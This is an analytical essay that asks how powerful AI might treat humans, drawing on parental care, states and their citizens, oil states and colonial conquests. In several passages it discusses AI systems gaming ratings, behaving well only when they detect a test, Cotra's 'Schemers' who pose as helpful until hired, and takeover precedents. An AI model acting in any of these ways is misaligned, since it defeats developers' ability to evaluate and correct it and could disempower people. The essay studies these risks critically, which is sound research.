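An AI system that cared for people as a parent does would have to refuse some of them things for the sake of others, which would be no worse than what happens in any large family. A bigger problem might be what the system gives up by helping people. Selection has favoured a mother's stopping feeding one child because another child benefits. An AI system could be giving up projects that benefit nobody, and then the value it places on those projects (C) might exceed the benefit of its help (B) long before people had what they needed.

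### Where care fails, and where it holds without kinship

Parents sometimes kill their children. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson collected anthropologists' accounts of infanticide from societies around the world. Usually the husband was not the father, the baby was deformed or very ill, or the mother could not raise it, for example because she had twins or no man to support her. In the terms of Hamilton's rule, relatedness is low in the first case, the benefit of care is low in the second, and the cost is high in the third.

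Killings of infants are rare in rich countries today. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about seven homicides a year for every 100,000 infants between 2008 and 2017. Abuse and neglect are much more common, and American officials confirm them for roughly 2 per cent of infants each year. Even so, parents treat their children far better than people treat farm animals.

Daly and Wilson also compared stepfathers with genetic fathers. In Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers each year beat to death about 320 of every million children under five who lived with them, compared with fewer than three per million for genetic fathers. Daly and Wilson attributed the difference to relatedness: a stepfather is not related to the child, so he has weaker parental feeling to restrain him.

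Other researchers have disputed the size of the effect and its cause. Hans Temrin and colleagues found no excess of killings by step-parents in Sweden. Daly and Wilson replied that stepchildren are older on average than other children, and that the excess reappears among children of the same age. The philosopher David Buller suggested that officials are quicker to record an injury as abuse when a stepfather is in the house. That could inflate the figures for abuse, though it is less likely to explain deaths. In 2019 Gavin Nobes and colleagues re-examined the British data, put the ratio for young children at about sixteen, and argued that stepfathers' younger age explained some of the remaining excess. An excess risk probably exists, but its cause is uncertain. Even by Daly and Wilson's Canadian figure, more than 99.9 per cent of young children with stepfathers did not die this way in a given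 year.

Adoptive parents are usually no more closely related to their children than stepfathers are, but they treat them much better. Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found that maltreatment in the Netherlands was more common than average in stepfamilies but not in adoptive families. Laura Hamilton and colleagues (2007) compared about 13,000 American households with first-grade children and found that adoptive couples gave their children at least as much time and money as genetic parents did. Adoptive parents have chosen to raise a child and have usually been vetted by an agency, whereas a stepfather has chosen a partner who already had a child.

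So relatedness explains how parental motives evolved, but an individual parent can have them without being related to the child. This is somewhat encouraging for Hinton, since AI systems will not be anyone's genetic relatives. But adoptive parents draw on feelings that had already evolved for other purposes, whereas a developer would have to create those feelings or something with the same effect.

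### What could replace relatedness in a trained system

In Hamilton's rule, the recipient's gain affects what selection favours only through r. The counterpart in training would be a link between people's welfare and the signal that adjusts the network. An opinion piece at illuminem proposes such a link, with developers rewarding systems for human well-being as well as for success at a task.

This link is looser than the one in a family. A gene for parental care spreads through surviving children, so it can't keep spreading if the children die. A training signal depends on ratings or tests, and a system can score well by flattering the raters. It might also behave well only when it detects a test, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect" after the cars that were rigged to pass emissions tests. The cuckoo succeeds because a cue no longer reliably indicates what it used to, and the same can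 happen to a rating.

Hardly anyone has tried to build what Hinton describes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered “Not really”. Balogh tried it in a very small simulated world, where a few people get thirsty and a learning program can bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the program has to replace it first.

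Balogh first shows that if nothing in the program's objective or inputs depends on what happens to the thirsty people, it learns the same way whichever outcomes count as harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the program's own objective. Balogh supplies it with a fixed definition of harm, a learned measure of how acceptable each action is, and a veto that removes unacceptable actions before the program chooses. A penalty would not be enough if the program's own rewards could grow without limit. For example, a penalty of 10 for ignoring a thirsty person outweighs a task worth 8, but not one worth 12. The veto works however much the task is worth. In the experiments, protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after the "mother" network that had taught them was gone.

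The result shows that learned care can survive further learning under strict conditions. One condition is that someone must be able to list in advance everything that counts as harm, which is possible for glasses of water but very hard for human life in general. The veto also constrains the program without making it want to avoid harm. Balogh has no general result on whether the program would choose to keep the veto, and Hinton's argument about self-modification depends on that choice.

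### Replies to Hinton

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own. As The Decoder reported in *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants to wire AI systems so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The guardrails, which he compares to instincts, would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not running people over.

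The two men agree less than this suggests, because the AI LeCun proposes would obey people and the AI mother Hinton imagines would not. LeCun also observes that parental drives lead humans and many other species to nurture helpless animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat, so care can extend beyond the relatives for whom it evolved. People extend it selectively, though, and treat dogs differently from pigs.

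The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, agrees and adds that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. People mainly need the system to behave well, and it isn't obvious that good behaviour requires hormones. But hormones help keep a tired mother caring when it would be easier not to, and a machine would need something that serves the same purpose.

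Boran's main complaint is that the metaphor is sexist, since it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She also notes that critics regard maternal instinct as partly a myth. The evidence on infanticide partly supports her, because it shows that mothers' care depends on their circumstances. But fathers and adoptive parents also care for infants, so Hinton could say "parental" instead without losing anything. Boran would prefer governance and accountability to AI mothers, but the two are compatible. A law that made developers responsible for their systems would not settle what motives those systems should have.

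The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference as Hinton, said Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred collaborative relationships between humans and AI. Both would object to a future in which people permanently have the role of babies.

Parents overrule their children, then gradually stop. Rousse (2026) discusses both stages in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Drawing on the writer Brian Christian, he notes that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of their longer-term good, as a parent does when pulling a toddler out of the road. An AI system that stopped an adult from climbing mountains might have the same motive, but it would still be acting as that adult's master.

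Parents can justify overruling a toddler partly because the child will grow up. Rousse, following the psychologist Alison Gopnik, holds that a good caregiver supports the other person's developing autonomy. Stuart Russell has warned of the opposite outcome, what he calls enfeeblement, in which people hand more and more work to machines until they no longer know how to run their own civilization. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be the capacity to care about anything. He would have an AI system, for example, help people put their own concerns into words instead of writing the words for them.

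Hinton's version leaves some room for this. One of his slides in Toronto said that AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". He also told Zhao that mothers of disabled children still want them to do the best they can. That comparison fits better than the one with a baby, because in his picture humans never catch up with AI, so parental authority never ends as it usually does. A good AI parent might have to deny people help they wanted so that they kept their skills, and people might resent this much as infants resent weaning.

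### Humanity as the parent

Others compare humans to the parents and AI systems to the children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name and expected them eventually to take over from us. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He points out that our biological descendants would also come to have different values from ours and eventually displace us, and that people mostly accept this. He suggests thinking of AI systems as descendants too.

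This is mainly an argument about what people should be willing to accept. A parent may be glad that her children will inherit her house, but not that they might force her out of it early. Human generations also replace one another slowly, as the older ones die, while AI systems could overtake people who are still alive.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the comparison to how developers should behave. It cites Alan Turing, who likened training a machine to raising a child, and the futurist Jerome Glenn, who compares today's narrow AI to small children, human-level AI to teenagers and superintelligence to adults. Under the paper's proposal, developers would gradually reduce their control as AI matured and would negotiate its goals with it. Human parents can give up control with some confidence because billions of earlier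 children have grown up, mostly into tolerable adults. Developers would have no such record to rely on, because nobody has raised a superintelligence.

This forecast depends on how grown children treat their parents, and Hamilton's rule is less reassuring about that than it is about how parents treat their children. Relatedness is still 1/2, but a mother past childbearing will have no more offspring, so helping her brings little reproductive benefit, except where she helps raise grandchildren. Selection has therefore favored devotion to elderly parents much less strongly than devotion to infants.

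Many people look after their parents. In the United States, adult children make up roughly half of the relatives and friends who give unpaid care to older people with disabilities. But Yongjie Yon and colleagues (2017) pooled 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that about one in six people aged 60 or over had suffered some form of abuse in the past year. Psychological abuse was the most common kind. The estimate includes abuse by partners and others, so it is too high to use as a base rate for abuse by one's own children.

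Ageing parents also have protections that humanity might lose, such as property and access to the courts. Singapore passed a law in 1995 that lets parents over 60 who cannot support themselves claim maintenance from their children, which suggests that its legislators did not trust affection alone. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues reported in *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985) that grown children visited and telephoned more often when their parents had more wealth to leave, provided there was more than one child to compete for it. Maria Perozek found in 1998 that this result did not hold up under a fuller analysis, so the role of inheritance is unclear. The capability gap between a healthy adult and an elderly parent is also tiny compared with the gap people fear between AI and humans, and adult children know that they will be old themselves.

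### The eight-year-old heir

In *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines someone with a child's weakness and an employer's authority. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to advise him. He must hire an adult to run the company and manage his affairs, choosing from many applicants using whatever interviews or trials he can think up.

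Cotra sorts the applicants by motive. Saints really want to help the heir. Sycophants want to please him in the short term or satisfy the letter of his instructions, regardless of the consequences. Schemers want the job because it gives them access to the company, which they can use for their own plans. All of them could do well in a trial that an eight-year-old designs and marks. If he hires a Sycophant or a Schemer, he may be grown up before he notices, and by then it could be too late to fix the mistake. The heir stands for the people who train an AI system, the trials stand for the training, and the adult he hires stands for the resulting system.

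Evolution selected the mother of Hinton's baby through the survival of children over millions of years, but the heir has to choose a guardian by his own judgment. Developers are in the heir's position. They may want an AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, but they can only choose by what they can observe, and a Sycophant would look very much the same.

The guardians of real heirs of this kind have behaved very differently from one another. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard became his protector, took the crown within three months, and probably had him killed. Louis XV of France became king at five. The Duke of Orléans governed for him and handed over power when Louis came of age in 1723, although the duke had a strong claim to the throne if the boy died. Neither boy chose his guardian, and in both countries other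 powerful adults had a stake in what happened to the king.

Developers have some advantages over an eight-year-old. They can run the same candidate through thousands of trials, study its internal workings, and use weaker systems they already trust to help grade its answers. These methods could catch many Sycophants, whose flattery leaves mistakes that a careful check can find. A Schemer that recognized the trials would be harder to catch, because it would have a strong reason to act like a Saint until it had the job.

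## States and citizens

Adults also live under a far stronger agent, their government, which can tax them, imprison them or send them to war. No citizen can stop it alone. Natural selection did not give governments anything like parental affection, but many still pay for schools, hospitals and pensions. Others have shot or starved millions of their own people.

### An artificial person

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than the people who make it for their protection. He had machines in mind, since he had just compared a living body to the springs and wheels of a watch. Developers who want to build a superintelligent servant similarly hope that something stronger than its makers will serve them.

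In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents. People built them, but they act on a scale that no person could, and he doesn't think the thoughts and actions of their members can fully explain what they do. He credits them with helping to reduce poverty and disease, and blames them for world wars and environmental damage.

States have superhuman strength but not superhuman intelligence. As Runciman points out, Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than the people in them, and he wanted a state that would work even under a foolish king. States surpass their citizens in force and organization, so their record doesn't cover a gap in intelligence, which is what worries people most about AI.

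Hobbes's account of where states come from is also generous to them. Many states began when conquerors started taxing the conquered, and the sociologist Charles Tilly compared Europe's early rulers to racketeers who sell protection from dangers they have partly created. If Tilly was right, citizens gained some control over rulers who already had power over them, largely because they had things the rulers needed, and never designed the state to serve them.

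### From pensions to mass killing

Governments in rich countries spend an average of about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social support. At the other end of the range, the best-known figures are from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who estimated in *20th Century Democide* that governments killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number of soldiers who died in battle. He called these killings democide, which he defined in *Democide in Totalitarian States* as the murder of any person or people by a government. He attributed about 138 million of the deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

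Rummel summed up the pattern as "Power kills". He thought divided power restrains killing because churches, unions, parties and newspapers pull officials in different directions. Few officials then share the single-minded drive that mass murder requires, and those who do must worry that a colleague will tell the press.

Other scholars have disputed Rummel's numbers. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) found that the estimates for communist Yugoslavia rested largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased authors. In *A Reply to Rummel*, he argued that the fault lay in Rummel's method and might affect estimates for other countries too. The Soviet figures suggest that this concern was justified. Rummel thought the Soviet labour camps had probably killed almost 40 million people, but Soviet records, which are incomplete, show fewer than two million deaths in camps and labour colonies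 between 1930 and 1953.

Even if Rummel's totalitarian figure were three times too high, it would still be more than twenty times the democratic one. Barbara Harff, who reviewed Rummel's book critically in 1996, later studied the wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. She found that such a crisis was about three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder under an autocracy as under a democracy. Her ratio is much smaller than Rummel's, partly because she counted episodes rather than deaths and looked only at countries already in crisis.

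Absolute power doesn't always lead to mass killing. The Khmer Rouge killed about 31 per cent of Cambodians in less than four years, by Rummel's estimate, whereas the Soviet leaders after Stalin kept a one-party state and killed comparatively few of their citizens. Rummel called extreme power a necessary condition for mass killing, which also needs a trigger such as a war or an attempted coup.

Almost all the people democracies killed were foreigners, many in bombed cities or in colonies. Voters who restrained their government at home did much less to protect people who had no vote. Anyone who uses the state as a precedent for AI therefore has to ask whether humanity would be in the position of its citizens or of foreigners.

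### Why rulers look after people they need

The usual explanation for why rulers treat citizens well starts with a ruler's need for money and force to stay in power. Educated, healthy workers produce more that he can tax, so schools and clinics bring him a return. He also needs soldiers who will fight and clerks who will do their jobs. If these people can refuse or rebel, he has to offer them something.

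*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that states' dependence on their citizens may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. Even tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, towards the end of a war for which it had called up millions.

But it matters whether the ruler needs willing help or only labour. Stalin's government wanted timber and gold from its prisoners and worked many of them to death, because it could replace them. Schools also have more than one use. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

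### The winning coalition

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues turned part of this explanation into a formal theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W may be about half of it. In a one-party state, S might be millions of party members, while W is a few hundred generals and officials.

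A leader can buy support with private rewards, such as cash and contracts, which only his supporters receive, or with public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a country has ten million people and its leader has $100 million a year to spend. He can divide the money among his supporters or pipe clean water to every home. Each resident values the water at $50 a year.

| Size of W | Cash for each supporter | Value of the water to each supporter |
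|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 4,000,000 | $25 | $50 |

The water costs $100 million and is worth $500 million to the country, or $50 to each person. Even if two leaders are equally selfish, one who needs only 1,000 supporters will still hand out cash, while one who needs four million votes will provide the water. The switch comes when W, the number of supporters a leader needs, reaches two million, because $100 million in cash then gives each supporter only $50.

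The size of S determines how easily the leader can replace a supporter. If the leader draws his 1,000 supporters from a million party members, a supporter who defects to a rival has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance (W/S) of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. Supporters will therefore stay loyal for far less than $100,000 each, and the leader can keep the difference. If the selectorate is 2,000 nobles, the chance is 1 in 2, and the leader has to pay more for loyalty.

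The budget has been fixed so far, but suppose clean water keeps people healthy enough to pay an extra $150 million a year in tax. Even the leader with 1,000 supporters should then provide it, since he will have $50 million more to share among them. Citizens can therefore benefit from being productive even if they have no say. If the leader's money comes from oil wells, healthier citizens don't bring him this extra revenue, so he goes back to handing out cash.

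Critics doubt that W itself explains how states treat their citizens. Nearly all countries with a large W are democracies, which also tend to have free newspapers and independent courts. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that much of the evidence for W no longer held once they controlled for democracy.

### What oil does to governments

Oil offers a partial test of the argument about revenue, because a government that owns oil wells can grow rich without a productive population. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that depend mainly on such income. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, Michael Ross found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy off opponents and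 pay for larger security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark does not show what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil. They instead followed countries over time, using some records going back to 1800. They found that rising income from oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic, and some of their results showed a slight association with more democracy.

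Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reran that analysis in 2014 and found that oil had hindered moves to democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect depends on who collects the money. The two sides still disagree, and the evidence supports at most a tendency for oil to hinder moves to democracy.

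Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar oil and gas income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept the wealth. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did.

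Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its people now own an investment fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

### Governments that no longer need people

Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil, but on a much larger scale. If AI systems do nearly all the work, governments will raise their money from AI companies and the firms that use them, and will have little financial reason to educate or support anyone. This would be a large change, since corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Unlike oil, which runs out and needs people to manage it, AI would keep improving and could replace the managers too.

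"The Intelligence Curse" argues that revolt would probably not help citizens as it helped Omanis. A government could detect plots with AI surveillance and defeat uprisings with autonomous drones. A ruler who made concessions under threat could also withdraw them once the danger passed. The paper concludes that strong democratic institutions are probably necessary to escape the curse.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in which no AI system needs to seize power. Governments adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials, because rival states are adopting it, and because AI soldiers don't plot coups. In their milder scenario, elections continue and public services may improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that citizens can no longer understand. In the harsher one, people lose basic freedoms or cannot afford the land and energy they need to live.

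In terms of the earlier example, AI removes the extra $150 million in tax that healthy workers pay and also shrinks W. A dictator who needs 1,000 generals and officials today might need only the twenty people who control the machines. If nobody controlled the machines, the coalition might contain no humans.

The argument is strong on incentives but weaker on everything else. Drago and Laine exaggerate when they write that powerful actors don't care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". Rich countries give roughly a third of one per cent of their national income in foreign aid to people who neither vote for them nor pay them taxes, and only some of this aid serves the donors' interests.

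Even goodwill on that scale could be worth a lot. The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year. If AI raised that a hundredfold, a third of one per cent would be about $33 trillion a year, or roughly $4,000 for every person alive. The money would buy less if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The theory also assumes that a ruler mainly wants power and money, which fits most human governments fairly well. A superintelligent system that ruled directly would have whatever motives its training gave it. If it didn't depend on humans, it would have one less reason to treat them well, but it might have others.

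### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In their account, each change makes the next one more likely. He says they leave out the feedback that works the other way, such as protest, political movements and refusal to use a technology.

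He also argues that people respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them powerless could cause an upheaval before AI can do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

He makes a good case that the change would not be smooth, but he doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues reply to the general objection that people would notice and coordinate by pointing out that companies could use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. Unrest might even speed up automation, since a government that fears mutiny has a reason to replace its soldiers.

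The history of voting rights suggests that people would do better to act early. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of higher wages or welfare would not have satisfied the poor, who knew that the rich could break it once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote gave the poor power that was harder to take back.

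Citizens have kept some rights after governments stopped needing the contributions that had helped win them. Britain and the United States ended conscription in the twentieth century without taking the vote from the men they no longer called up. Pensioners also vote, and they often benefit considerably from public spending. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers. No state has yet been able to do without its people altogether, so there is no record of what happens to people's rights when a state no longer needs them.

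Every state so far has had to act through human beings, who can refuse orders. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. That October the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the East German government fell within months. Refusal is an unreliable protection, since other Chinese commanders obeyed and Xu went to prison. But if a government's AI soldiers always obeyed it, citizens would lose even that protection. A superintelligent system acting for itself would have no human subordinates to refuse its orders.

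### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that humans would be slaves to such a system even if it were kind. He starts from a remark attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow objects that even a well-treated pet depends on its owner's will.

He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take the other's interests into account. The capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if it is never used. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

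On this view, a state can be far stronger than any one citizen without dominating its citizens, if they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. People could not do that to a superintelligence. Even if it consulted them about everything, it would be free to ignore them. By this standard, Hinton's caring AI mother would also dominate people.

Developers might try to build a system that could never want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with this limit would count as a genuine agent. Locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes in them. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

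Sparrow gives no reason to expect cruelty, so his argument doesn't change the chance of kind treatment. By his standard, though, living under a benevolent dictator would be a bad outcome even for a contented people. Most people would still much prefer a kind master to a cruel one.

### Corporations

Companies are also stronger than most of the people they deal with. Like states, they treat people better when they need their willing cooperation. Drago and Laine mention the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley firms offer to programmers, who could easily work for a competitor. Runciman describes the migrants who built Qatar's stadiums for the 2022 World Cup. They had no union, their employers showed little regard for their safety, and nobody knows how many died.

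Companies that depend on customers' money do not always treat them well either. Cigarette companies depended on smokers, but a smoker could buy cigarettes for forty years before they killed him, and for decades the companies publicly denied dangers that their own researchers knew about.

Most corporations pursue profit, a narrower aim than that of states, which makes them a closer match for an AI system that pursues one measurable objective. They also answer to governments, which can fine them, break them up or imprison their directors. Their record shows how powerful agents behave under supervision, so it would be a poor guide to a superintelligence that no government could supervise.

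According to Smith, who reviewed *The Handover* for *Literary Review*, Runciman expects states and corporations to be the best means of restraining AI. That could work while they remain stronger than the AI systems. Runciman also fears that states, corporations and AI systems might learn to cooperate and leave people out. He notes that states and corporations still depend at least partly on the humans who make them up, but thinking machines could change that.

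## Colonizers and the colonized

Many of the foreigners whom democracies killed lived in colonies. European empires ruled hundreds of millions of people who had no vote, and some of the conquests began with only a few hundred soldiers. People who worry about AI have taken an interest in how small those forces were.

### Three small conquests

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes three colonizers in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

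Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and also has to fight its own side, as Cortés did when he defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him. He thinks the conquerors had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better, and guesses that they also had more experience with this sort of strategy and diplomacy. An AI system might therefore need only a modest lead to take over. He suggests that the conflict could start between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the advisers in charge.

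In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. Spaniards made up at most about one in eighty of the attackers, so it is misleading to say that a few hundred men conquered Mexico. The war was also an uprising by Tlaxcala and other cities against the Aztecs, with Spanish help. This history offers little reassurance about AI, since an AI system could recruit human allies too.

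The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans did better than most. They kept their own council and some privileges, but they had to pay tribute, and epidemics devastated them too.

Some readers objected that disease explains the conquests better than cunning does. Smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo first added a caveat, “In times of chaos & disruption, at least”, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. Kokotajlo's best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war, though he wanted only ports, not whole empires. It is hard to tell how far a modest lead would have taken the Spanish in Mexico and Peru without smallpox. The Spanish also took longer to establish control than the famous dates suggest. They were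 still fighting Inca resistance in Peru in 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

These cases are evidence about how a stronger party gains control. They don't settle how it then treats the people it has conquered, which varied enormously between colonies.

### What happened to the colonized

In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, and that the population had fallen by about 90 per cent by 1600. The 1492 figure is very uncertain, and other scholars' estimates range from under 10 million to over 100 million.

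Most scholars think that diseases from Europe and Africa killed more people than anything else, but nobody has a reliable figure for their share. Conquest made epidemics deadlier, because people who were hungry, overworked or fleeing were less able to survive an infection or nurse one another. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, the population collapsed before the first recorded smallpox epidemic in 1518. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 people lived there when Columbus arrived, and a Spanish count in 1514 found about 26,000. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, but forced labour in the gold mines, hunger and violence clearly did much of the harm.

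An AI system would have no infections to pass on by accident, so a forecaster should give less weight to the deaths that disease alone would have caused. The deaths from forced labour and lost farmland are more relevant, because the colonizers' goals led to them.

Tasmania had perhaps 6,000 Aboriginal people when British colonists arrived in 1803. The colonists wanted the grassland for sheep and had convicts to do the work. After years of killing on both sides, officials moved most of the roughly 200 survivors to a smaller island in the 1830s, where most soon died. The Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out, though writers long described them as extinct. Some women had children with seal hunters on nearby islands, and about 30,000 people in Tasmania now identify as Aboriginal. But all of their original languages fell out of use.

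The British wanted taxes, trade and soldiers from India, and they needed Indians to provide them. Around 1900, only about a thousand senior officials governed nearly 300 million people, through a much larger number of Indian clerks, police and troops. The population grew from about 290 million in 1901 to 390 million in 1941. But the famine of 1876–78 killed more than five million people while merchants kept exporting grain, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million. India has had no famine on that scale since independence, which the economist Amartya Sen attributes to elections and a free press.

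A few countries escaped colonial rule. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central river basin alone. To stay independent, Siam accepted unfavourable trade treaties and gave up large areas of territory. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with an army of about 100,000, many of whom carried modern rifles that the emperor had bought from Europeans. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country for five years.

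Colonizers' dependence on the colonized explains part of the difference between Tasmania and India, as it does between governments that need their subjects and those that don't. It does not explain Hispaniola, where the mine owners needed workers and still worked them to death. The owners could replace the dead with captives from other islands, and later from Africa. Rivalry among the stronger parties helped Siam and Ethiopia. Siam was useful to Britain and France as a buffer, and Ethiopia could buy guns from one European country to use against another.

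### When force pays better than exchange

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain when colonizers would fight for land and when they would buy it, using the case of white settlers and American Indians. They argued that the choice depended on how many resources fighting would take compared with negotiating.

Suppose some land is worth $100,000 to a group of settlers and $60,000 to the tribe that lives there. In a war the settlers would have an even chance of winning and would lose $30,000 in lives and supplies. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100,000 − $30,000 = $20,000 to them. If a treaty costs them $10,000 to negotiate, buying the land at any price below $70,000 is better for them than fighting. A war would cost the tribe $20,000, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $60,000 − $20,000 = $10,000 to it. Any price between $10,000 and $70,000 is better for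 both sides than war.

The table gives this case first, then what happens when the settlers get stronger and when negotiating becomes harder.

| Settlers' chance of winning | Cost of war to settlers | Value of fighting | Cost of negotiating | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 90% | $5,000 | $85,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 90% | $5,000 | $85,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |

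In the second row a treaty is still possible, because the tribe now expects to lose $14,000 by fighting and would leave without payment. The settlers' greater strength has mainly lowered the price of the land. In the third row the settlers prefer war even if the tribe offers the land for free, since a treaty would leave them with $80,000 and a war with $85,000. Negotiating might cost that much if the tribe's boundaries were unclear or no leader could bind all of its members.

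The record fits this fairly well. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles with them in every decade from 1790 to 1840. For the next three decades, it fought more battles than it signed treaties. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives two reasons for the change. Land rights were less clear among the Plains peoples, who followed the bison, than among the farming peoples further east. A standing army also reduced the burden of fighting on the settlers. One account dates the army's effect from the Mexican War of the 1840s, the other from the years after the Civil War.

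An army matters partly because other people pay for it. Suppose the war in the last two rows costs $50,000 in total, of which distant taxpayers pay $45,000. The war is then worth only $40,000 to the country as a whole, much less than a treaty, but the settlers still prefer it. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) uses this point to explain an unusual peace. French settlers called Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now Canada, for more than a century without serious violence between them. No government would fight for the Acadians, so they would have borne the whole cost of a war. In Quebec, a colony of 3,215 people, the French crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665, and the soldiers marched against the Mohawks. However, the Acadians farmed mostly tidal marshes that they had drained, so they may simply have had less to fight about.

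Counting treaties makes the early period look kinder than it was. The Cherokee lost their land in Georgia under an 1835 treaty that a small group signed without the Cherokee Nation's authority. The army then marched the rest west, and perhaps a quarter of them died. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the US government used its military strength to lower the price of Indian land.

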